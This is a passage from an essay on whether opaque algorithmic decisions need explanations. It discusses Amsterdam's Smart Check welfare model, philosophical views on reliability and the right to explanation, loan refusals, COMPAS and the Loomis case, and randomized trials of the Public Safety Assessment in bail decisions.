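These results challenge Robbins's claim that an explanation has no ethical value when people can verify the output independently, as when a doctor orders a biopsy. People can verify a route through a maze on their own, but the explanation still helped because it made them more likely to do so. An explanation may therefore prevent harm by making a check easy enough that people don't skip it.

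A loan officer can't check whether an applicant will default, so she has no equivalent of the finished maze. An explanation would probably help her check a missed payment if it took her straight to the entry in the bank's records.

None of these experiments tested exactly what Robbins has in mind, because participants were looking for wrong answers rather than unacceptable reasons. An officer who misses a bad price estimate might still notice "race" in a list of the model's reasons, but she is much less likely to notice a proxy for race, especially if she has just approved two hundred lists in a row.

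### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam gave vetting a much better chance of working than most lenders would. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city developed the model, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model's results.

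Smart Check was a learned model, fitted to about 3,400 past investigations, but people could see how it reached each score. It belonged to the same family as the additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. Smart Check flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

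The city vetted the considerations before using them and settled on 15, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. This was a clear improvement on the city's older Fraud Scorecard, which counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the new model.

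The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to end. Changing the model's inputs could not have met its objection, which was that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everybody with an algorithm was disproportionate.

The city first tested the model on applications it had already received. It had experts reinvestigate those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it, although citizenship wasn't among its inputs. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

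Even this didn't settle which group the model treated worse. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of Dutch citizens and 33.3% of non-citizens, so a flag was less reliable for a Dutch citizen. The city decided to focus on the burden of needless investigation on each group as a whole. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who hadn't. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants then almost disappeared.

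In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged under the old process. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

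Lighthouse Reports can explain part of this. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The cut-off was therefore probably too low, and the city could have fixed that by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Vetting the inputs couldn't have revealed any of this. An official could reasonably decide that the number of registered addresses is relevant to a welfare application, and she could read how the model used it. But she had to see the model's results for actual applicants to learn that the model as a whole would wrongly flag more women. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, goes further, saying that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. The trial on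 old applications found one bias before it could affect anyone, but it did not reveal the biases in the pilot.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, but he admitted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

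Caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate. Amsterdam's own analysis had found that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but the Pulitzer Center says the city has postponed it several times.

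## Justifying a decision by the record of the tool that made it

Amsterdam learned more about Smart Check from the pilot's results than from the list of its 15 inputs. This suggests that a lender could justify refusing an applicant by showing that its model made accurate predictions about thousands of earlier applicants, without naming the considerations behind the refusal. If such a record is enough, premise 1 of the catch-22 is false, because a decision can harm somebody without needing a justifying explanation. Nobody would have to vet the model's considerations, so the catch wouldn't arise.

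### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

People often demand that a medical system, or the expert who relies on it, show how a finding follows from known causes and principles of medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London replies that doctors often can't do this themselves. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding it. Few people would say doctors should have withheld these drugs in the meantime. As Buijsman reports, London concludes that putting explanation ahead of accuracy can harm patients when doctors don't know the underlying causes. A less accurate system may miss diseases or lead to unnecessary tests.

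Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie professional obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. But they also see opacity as a problem. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretable systems partly on practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer them to more accurate opaque ones, and a system has no benefit if doctors ignore it.

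The comparison with drugs supports less than it seems to. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she can say that this patient should take it because he has bipolar disorder and trials have shown that lithium prevents episodes. Robbins asks only for considerations like these, not for the mechanism. A doctor who operates because an opaque model recommended surgery can't say what about the patient called for it.

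London could answer that the model's output is itself a consideration. Doctors already treat blood tests this way, since a marker in the blood can predict a disease long before anyone knows why. A lender could tell the applicant that its network estimates her risk of default at 38%, and that about 38% of past borrowers with that estimate defaulted. The lender would then be giving her a fact about her case and explaining why it matters.

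But an acceptable consideration has to be permissible as well as relevant. A good record shows that the score is relevant to repayment, but not that the lender is permitted to use it, since the score might be accurate partly because it stands in for race.

### What makes a tool reliable

Durán and Jongsma, who made the regress argument against explanation tools, respond by doing without explanations. Under their view, called computational reliabilism, people are right to believe a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example Buijsman quotes, a doctor may trust a program's recommended dose of chemotherapy because the program is reliable, without knowing how it arrived at the dose.

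Durán judges a program's reliability by its accuracy, by how people specified, coded and maintained it, and by whether experts would expect its inputs to bear on the question. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail his standard even if it did well in tests, because expert knowledge suggests that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

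This brings back some vetting, but not enough to recreate the catch-22. The expert judges the program once, as a whole, and only has to know that faces are a bad basis for the prediction. She doesn't need to know how much anything should count, so what she knows is far from enough to write a rule that would replace the program. But she might approve several hundred ordinary financial facts one by one and never learn that a network combines a few of them into a proxy for race.

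In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that nobody needs to understand a model to find out whether it discriminates. According to Buijsman, she thinks researchers can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes for different groups, and can often correct it with methods that also work on opaque models. Amsterdam's experience supports her on detection but is less encouraging about correction, because the retrained model was biased in the opposite direction. Comparing groups also can't explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

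Krishnan also suggests that when a person disagrees with the model, knowing which features it used is enough for her to decide what to do. Buijsman doubts this, because lists of important features have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

### Right often enough

According to Buijsman, these arguments share an idea with John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice, which covers cases where people know what the right outcome would be but have no procedure that guarantees it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and free the innocent, but every trial system sometimes fails. On this account, a trial procedure is just if it reaches the right outcome often enough, and a particular verdict is justified if the court applied the procedure consistently, even if the verdict is wrong. A lender could defend refusing a loan in the same way if it consistently applied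 an accurate model.

This account fits loans less well than trials. If the network's estimates are accurate, 62 of every 100 applicants with a 38% risk would repay, so the lender can't claim that this applicant would probably default and can only defend its policy. Its cut-off of 20% makes sense if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. If a repaid loan earns £100, lending to 100 people with her risk would bring in £6,200 and cost £15,200. The loss of £9,000 is a good reason to have the policy, but she might reasonably object that she is being refused a loan because of what 38 other people would do.

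The other side can also use Rawls's example. Trials are reliable partly because the accused can hear the evidence and answer it. If a court replaced that stage with an accurate prediction of guilt, it would lose a way of catching mistakes.

The record also has to cover the final decisions. Buijsman points out that a model's accuracy doesn't determine how good those decisions will be when people use its output to make them. The experiment with hotel reviews showed that people can ignore an accurate system and do no better than they would have alone. A lender that wants to justify refusals by a record therefore needs to test its loan officers and its model together.

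Defenders of opaque models often add that human reasons are opaque too. London asks why anyone should hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, who explain their own decisions imperfectly. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure answered in 2021 that this is the wrong comparison, because hospitals and courts have hearings, reviews and appeals that make up for what individuals can't explain. His answer resembles the one Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan gave about bureaucracies, but it leaves open whether institutions could also make up for what an opaque model can't explain.

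### Why the surgeon's record isn't enough

Robbins uses the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient to argue that a record can't justify a decision. Surgeons sometimes leave packing in a patient deliberately, to control heavy bleeding, and remove it in a later operation. Suppose a surgeon does this in 4 of 10,000 operations and forgets a sponge in another 4. She then makes the right decision about sponges 99.96% of the time, but when she leaves one behind, the chance that it is a mistake is one in two, so her overall record doesn't justify leaving it there.

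The surgeon has a superb overall record, but the nurse can learn almost nothing from it about the patient in front of her. A reason, such as "to stop the bleeding", would give her something about this patient that she can check.

A patient choosing a surgeon has no such evidence about a particular mistake, so it would be sensible to go by the surgeon's record. The example therefore shows only that a record isn't enough when somebody knows something about the case that the record doesn't reflect.

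Loan officers can be in the nurse's position. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system whose recommendation is the best one given its information. The person using it knows something else that, combined with the system's information, would show that the recommendation is terrible. But she can't combine them because she doesn't know what the system relied on.

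For instance, a loan officer might know that the lender's own software rejected many valid transfers in March. The officer should overrule the network if it refused the applicant mainly because she missed a payment that month, but the software fault may make no difference if it refused her mainly because of her debts. The officer can't learn from the network's record which reason it was.

### Outputs nobody can check

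A tool can have a record only if somebody can check whether its past outputs were right. Robbins divides AI outputs on this basis in his 2025 paper. He compares two questions he might ask his daughter. If she says she has cleaned her room, he can look, and if she has told the truth about this many times, he can believe her without looking. If she says that school was great, he has no way to check, so he might ask what made it great.

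A biopsy can confirm the output of a program that identifies cancerous moles. Moves in a game can be verified by the play that follows. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It looked strange at the time, but the rest of the game showed that it was very good.

"Best candidate" is like the answer about school, because even if the person a firm hires does well, a rejected applicant might have done better. Hiring committees also disagree about what makes a candidate good. Academics, for example, argue over whether to count a candidate's citations or read a sample of her writing. *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), also by Robbins, argues that nobody can say how effective a machine is at such evaluations. That would leave a firm with no record to cite.

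Robbins concedes more to reliabilism in his remark about the clean room than in his surgeon example. In that remark, he accepts a good record as grounds for believing an output that he could check but hasn't.

The most important cases fit neither group neatly, because people can check the output only after they have acted on it. They eventually learn whether a pneumonia patient survived or a borrower repaid, just as they learn whether a weather forecast was right, but no test like a biopsy can tell them beforehand. A record matters most in these cases, because it exists and nothing better is available when someone has to decide.

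Robbins treats a loan refusal as unverifiable, which seems only partly right. "She will default within two years" is a prediction that the lender can test if it makes the loan. "She should be refused" is an evaluation that depends on the cut-off and on which considerations the lender may use. The tool's record can support the prediction, but people at the lender have to defend the evaluation.

Even the prediction is hard to test on the people it affects most, because the lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could lend to some of them as an experiment, but on the figures above, that would cost about £9,000 for every 100 applicants at the same risk as this one.

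An organization can also create a record for a tool by replacing an evaluation with something easier to measure. A firm that can't test whether a program picks the best candidates could test whether it picks people who stay for two years. The program might do this very accurately, but its record would justify the hiring decision only if staying for two years is what makes a candidate good, which the firm would have to argue separately.

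### What the applicant is owed

Several philosophers think that an applicant could be entitled to reasons even if the lender never made a mistake. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Buijsman describes it, people need to be able to represent their own interests. Before a decision, they need to understand the rules well enough to pursue their goals. Afterwards, they need to be able to hold somebody to account for a mistake or unfair treatment.

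If a lender tells a rejected applicant only that its model is accurate, she can't do much to improve her chances or contest the decision. She doesn't know whether to pay off a debt or wait for her credit file to get older. If a missed payment counted against her because of a fault in the lender's software, she has no particular reason to mention it.

Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that AI systems create and intensify power over people, and that the use of this power must meet standards of legitimacy and proper authority. According to Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Lazar thinks the people who authorize such power need explanations to determine whether it is being used properly. Good outcomes wouldn't be enough, because a ruler who always decided well but answered to nobody would still have too much power.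 Lazar has a similar worry about opaque systems.

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. On a view like this, a lender can wrong an applicant by failing to consider her case properly, even if proper consideration would have led to the same refusal.

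Baum and colleagues add that somebody should be responsible for the decision. They imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who rejects April because she is a Black woman. April can blame him, and he may face legal action. If an automated system ranks her last for the same reason, she may have nobody she can properly blame, and Herbert would have less incentive to be careful. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should often make the final decision, and that this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation to be responsible for the decision.

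A lender could meet some of these demands without explaining individual refusals. It could publish what its model predicts, how accurate it is, how it treats different groups and how to appeal. Buijsman thinks this would help people object to the system as a whole but wouldn't help someone challenge the reasoning in her own case. An applicant might accept that the model is good and still have evidence that it was wrong about her.

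I think these arguments show that a record isn't always enough, but they support the rest of the catch-22 less well. They mostly concern what the applicant should be told, but the catch arises only for someone expert enough to judge the model's reasons.

### Judging the outcomes instead

Taylor accepts that explanations could promote fairness and autonomy but doubts that people have a right to them. She says that establishing such a right requires showing that the benefits justify the burden of providing explanations.

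Taylor raises three problems. First, nobody may be able to identify the factors that made a difference to an opaque model's output. Second, even if somebody can, people often need to know why a factor made a difference. For example, a short loan history might count against applicants because it indicates how responsibly they use credit, or because people with long histories tend to be richer. The second basis seems less fair. But a model has no reasons, so she thinks it makes no more sense to demand them from it than to ask a cloud why it rained. Third, a right to such explanations would require far more openness than anyone expected of bank managers or actuaries.

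Taylor recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or entrenches racism, that is reason enough to object to it, whatever is happening inside. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think.

The cloud is a poor comparison in one respect, because nobody chose to use it. The applicant can put her question to the lender, which chose the target, inputs and cut-off. Taylor notes that companies often keep their reasons for such choices secret, but that supports making them disclose more. Taylor's point is stronger against demands for the reason behind each learned weight, which the lender may not know either.

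She also admits it isn't clear how well a focus on outcomes would protect autonomy. Outcomes across thousands of applicants could show that a lender treats women unfairly, but a woman who was turned down couldn't learn from them what to change before she applies again.

Maclure concluded that organizations should have to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sees two ways to understand this. It could mean that somebody must know how the system reaches its outputs, a standard medicine has never met for drugs. Or it could mean that somebody must have good reasons for allowing the system, and there can be good reasons to allow an opaque one.

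Health systems already have ways to produce such reasons. Before a doctor uses a new tool, it may have gone through ethics review, trials, a regulator's safety assessment and a decision about public funding, and the doctor must then follow professional guidelines. Da Silva wants stricter standards of evidence and regular outside audits, but no general requirement that the tool be explainable. He imagines a tool that keeps outperforming doctors on new and varied groups of patients even though, according to SHAP, it seems to rely on odd factors. He would investigate this and keep using the tool.

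That seems right for many diagnostic tools, and it answers Maclure's point that only human decisions have institutions behind them. It is harder to apply to lending. A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing, and the patient can refuse the treatment. A lender's interests may conflict with the applicant's, and an applicant who is turned down can't refuse that decision. An institution's approval of the lender's model gives her a reason to think the model is acceptable in general, but not a way to challenge its output.

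### Good reasons that the model didn't use

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) offer a way to justify a particular output without knowing how the model reached it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which explain why somebody acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. Explaining a model would require its motivating reasons, which they think explanation tools can't provide, but justifying its output requires only normative reasons. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

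In the loan example, a lender might have a second program write the strongest argument for each output. For this applicant, it could cite repayments at 45% of income and a recent missed payment. If those reasons are good enough to refuse her, they are good enough regardless of what the network did with her postcode.

Robbins's chess player seems to be a counterexample, since the good reasons for his move weren't his own. The lender's position differs somewhat from the player's if a loan officer reads the case for refusal, finds it convincing and refuses for that reason. The reasons are then hers, and the network only prompted her to consider them.

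There is often a respectable case for either decision. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the man whose stated religion changed received plausible justifications for both his refusal and his approval, and a loan officer could find each convincing on its own. She would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two cases, so a lender that relies on good reasons given after the fact also has to check that it applies them consistently.

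This approach removes premise 2 of the catch-22, because nobody needs to know which considerations the model used. But it makes the vetting in premise 3 harder. Besides checking that debt is an acceptable consideration, the officer has to judge whether this much debt, together with one missed payment, is enough to justify a refusal.

If she can do that reliably, the network helps by suggesting an argument she might have missed, just as a research assistant can help a judge who still has to assess the arguments herself. But if she needs the network's estimate of the risk to tell whether the reasons are sufficient, she is relying on its record again.

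### Keeping the model away from the final decision

Buijsman proposes keeping the final decision explainable by using opaque models for other parts of the process. One of his examples is a system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, but it doesn't predict whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor makes a diagnosis from the test results.

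In another example, a health insurer uses a model to score each claim and automatically pays those that score high enough. Employees assess the rest without help from the model and approve many of them. Anyone whose claim is rejected can discuss it with the person who rejected it. Claimants have no reason to contest the automatic payments, and the company justifies these by the model's record, which it checks regularly.

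Buijsman doesn't treat this as an absolute rule. He accepts that if an opaque model led to better decisions despite the problems with oversight and correcting mistakes, there would be no objection based on outcomes. But he thinks the experiments on people's use of AI make such an improvement unlikely when the model's output is nearly the same as the decision.

The insurance example shows that every rejection can have a good reason while the procedure is unfair. Suppose two groups each have 50 invalid claims. The model pays 25 of the first group's by mistake and sends the other 25 to employees, along with all 50 of the second group's. If the employees reject every invalid claim they see, the second group gets twice as many rejections. Each rejected claimant receives a true and sufficient reason, but these reasons don't show that the model was more lenient with the first group. To discover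 this, the company would have to compare the claims it paid automatically in each group.

Being singled out for human attention can also be a burden. Smart Check had much the structure that Buijsman recommends, but its wrongful flags were still a serious objection to it. Even if an official could fully explain her final decision about somebody's benefits, that explanation wouldn't justify the investigation.

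The proposal accepts part of the catch-22. Buijsman agrees with Robbins that people should be able to explain high-stakes decisions and that opaque models shouldn't largely replace the people who make them. But he doesn't conclude that learned models are therefore useless. A doctor who can explain a diagnosis of sepsis from test results may still need a model to choose the tests, because being able to read the results doesn't mean she could write a rule for choosing which tests to run. Robbins might not object, since he also accepts a program that listens for cardiac arrest during emergency calls. Both allow an opaque model to help with a high-stakes decision as long as its job is limited.

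A lender would benefit less from this arrangement. It could let the network approve low-risk applicants and send everyone else to a loan officer without showing her the estimate. She would still know that the network hadn't approved them. If she counts that against an applicant, part of her reason for refusing is an opaque score. If she ignores it, the network's accuracy plays no part in the refusals, which are the decisions that most need a justification. For refusals, she could use a points score fitted to the repayment records, which is still a learned model but one the applicant can read.

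## Bail, sentencing and parole

American courts already use points scores much like the one suggested for loan refusals. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps a judge decide what to do with an arrested person before trial. It counts factors such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, which anyone familiar with bail hearings would think of. If people who know which factors matter can do without a learned model, bail should be one of the easiest places to show it.

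### Nine considerations out of 960

The PSA predicts whether a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime if the judge releases him. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the points for each prediction. The first two work like this:

| Consideration | Missing court | New crime |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 1 | 3 |
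| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – |
| An earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 |
| An earlier felony conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| An older missed court date | 1 | – |
| An earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 |

Under the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a 21-year-old with a pending charge, one missed court date last year and no convictions gets 3 points toward the risk of missing court and 6 toward the risk of a new crime. The PSA converts these totals to scales from 1 to 6, and a third set of points determines whether it adds a warning about violence. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the project that helps courts use the score, explains that each locality must also write its own table matching scores to release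 conditions. The weights are learned, but people write the policy that turns a prediction into a recommendation.

According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers collected 1,515,051 cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released before trial. The records contained 960 facts that might predict risk. The researchers tested these individually and in combination, and chose the nine that predicted best. Missed court dates and new crimes were at least 5% more common when one of the nine was present.

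A judge could probably have named all nine factors, along with dozens of others, but she probably wouldn't have known that a pending charge should count three times as much as a felony conviction. She might not have needed to know, since Dawes's experiments suggest that a score with equal points for each factor could rank defendants almost as well. The defendant's lawyer can check the sum with either set of points.

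### What COMPAS asks

Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells COMPAS to courts and prisons, and nobody outside the company can check how the tool calculates its scores. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes a questionnaire of 137 items, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1–4 low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

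Northpointe's user guide says that the risk scores depend mostly on criminal history. Many of the 137 answers may therefore matter only for a separate assessment of needs such as housing and treatment. Outsiders can't confirm this and, as *Psychological AI* points out, don't even know whether the formula is linear.

COMPAS may not be opaque in the way a neural network is, because its developer can presumably read the formula. But if the formula is a trade secret, a defendant is no better off.

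### What Eric Loomis could not find out

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart showing a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. His two sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

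Loomis argued on appeal that the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including an answer that he had 12 earlier arrests, so he could have corrected a mistake. But he couldn't see how much any answer counted. An expert for the defence testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

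Loomis and the state disagreed about how the program used his gender. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared him with other men.

Loomis therefore knew at least some of the considerations, but not their weights. The court decided without dissent that this was enough, because he could verify the answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong.

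The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may consider them when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the terms of probation, or assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, though the scores can't be the determining factor in that assessment. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports that include COMPAS scores must also include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

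These limits are hard to apply, because deciding that a man can't live safely under supervision comes close to deciding to imprison him.

The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added in her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. Because the other factors must justify the sentence on their own, a judge can rely on the score only when she doesn't need it. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS.

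Factors other than the risk score often support more than one sentence, so the score can determine which one a defendant receives. A low score might persuade a judge to choose probation for someone she could also have justified imprisoning. A defendant who scores high and goes to prison can't learn why he scored high.

### Two facts against 137 questions

The secrecy is harder to defend because COMPAS is not unusually accurate. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that these participants, who had little or no expertise in criminal justice, were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

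Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time. None of these figures is impressive. About 45% of the defendants in the data, who came from Broward County, Florida, reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time.

The result for untrained people may not carry over to judges. Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they were right, but judges rarely get such feedback. When the experiment was later repeated without it, the algorithms did clearly better than the people. This is a reason not to replace a score with intuition, though it doesn't count against replacing COMPAS with a shorter score.

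Elaine Angelino and colleagues produced an even simpler rule in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), using the same Broward County records. It predicts a new arrest for

1. men aged 18 to 20
2. anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
3. anyone with more than three earlier offences

and no new arrest for everybody else. Like the programs that fit points scores, theirs trades accuracy against length. It finishes with a proof that no other list it could have built would strike a better balance on the same data. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

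As with the port branch's lending rule, a clerk might have guessed which facts mattered, but she would have needed the data to settle on this rule.

The rule is simple enough for anyone to see that it predicts a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested again because he is young and male. A judge who saw only a COMPAS score of 8 couldn't tell whether it was based on similar reasons.

### Estimates of what a complex model could do

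A short rule that matches COMPAS may still fall short of the best possible model. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the strongest case for complex models in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained boosted trees on the records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and compared the model's predictions with judges' decisions. They estimated that following the model could reduce failures to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1%.

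These would be enormous gains over judges, but a short score might achieve some or most of them. *Psychological AI* describes select-regress-and-round, a method that picks a few inputs, fits their weights to data and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. Jongbin Jung and colleagues tested it in *Simple Rules to Guide Expert Classifications* (2020). Their bail rule used only age and the number of missed court dates, and it did far better than judges. Across 22 datasets, such rules rivalled much more complicated models. Their bail records were different from Kleinberg's, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Still, a court that wanted to improve on its judges' decisions would have good reason to try the short rule first.

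### Nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done

A defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a crime on the street, so researchers in all of these studies see those outcomes only for people who were released. This is why the PSA's developers discarded half of their cases.

Discarding those cases can mislead a model if judges know things that aren't in the records. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. The judge jails 100 of them for threatening witnesses in the courtroom and releases the rest, of whom 20 commit new crimes. A model fitted to the released defendants gives all 200 a risk of 20%. If half of those in jail would have committed crimes had they been released, the true figure is 35%, and a court that trusted the model and released everybody would see 70 defendants commit new crimes instead of the predicted 40.

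Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this by using differences between judges. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of another 100. Researchers can have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. That leaves 80 released people in each group, all with known outcomes. Comparing those outcomes shows whether the model chose better than the strict judge.

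But this can't test what would happen if the model released someone whom even lenient judges had jailed. The main estimates depend on inferring those outcomes from what happened with released defendants who had similar records.

### Trials with real judges

A randomized trial is another way around the problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials saw the PSA in a random half of cases from 2017 to 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) called it the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

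An official can make two kinds of mistake, requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it or releasing someone who then commits a crime. Researchers can count the second kind but not the first. A little algebra gives the total:

share of mistakes = share given cash bail − share who would offend if released + 2 × share released who did offend

Nobody knows the middle term. But because chance decided which cases came with a score, the term should be the same in both halves, so subtracting one total from the other cancels it. Suppose the score raises the use of cash bail from 25% to 26% of cases and lowers the share of cases in which the defendant is released and offends from 15% to 14%. Mistakes then fall by one percentage point (1 − 2 = −1), whatever the jailed defendants would have done if released.

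*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to interim data from 1,891 Dane County cases. Showing officials the PSA's recommendation increased their agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but didn't change their rate of mistakes. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to people, especially because it would have required cash bail from more defendants who didn't need it. A language model tested in the same paper also did worse than the officials.

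The final results were no more encouraging. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The score didn't noticeably affect missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. It did change decisions, though. Among defendants with a high new-crime score of 5, 45% could be released without paying bail when officials saw the score, compared with 58% when they didn't.

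Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail may also do little, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave well with bail and badly without it. If that is right, officials would gain little from setting bail differently, even if they could predict perfectly who will offend. This concern applies less to Kleinberg's estimates, because jail physically prevents people from missing court.

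The score seems to predict better in some other places. In a Pierce County study summarized in APPR's *PSA Research*, each extra point on the new-crime scale went with a 31% higher probability of a new arrest. But Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, advise limiting the use of the scores that predict missed court dates when deciding which services to provide. A lawyer can check the PSA's arithmetic anywhere, but only local testing can show whether the points suit a county's defendants.

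A second trial, in Utah, covered 9,855 cases. Judges there make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, so researchers could obtain everything the judges had seen. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas officials in Dane County had been more lenient. In 52.7% of cases without the score, judges required cash bail even though the recommendation would have been to release the defendant. With the score, this happened in 46.1% of cases.

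The PSA did carry some information about risk. Of the defendants whom judges released without seeing a score, 9.8% committed a new offence within two years if the PSA favoured release and 17.4% if it didn't.

Imai and colleagues object to risk scores more generally, because a score predicts what a defendant will do without bail but not whether bail would change it. Bail might stop one high-risk defendant from offending but make no difference to another, and it could even make a third more likely to offend.

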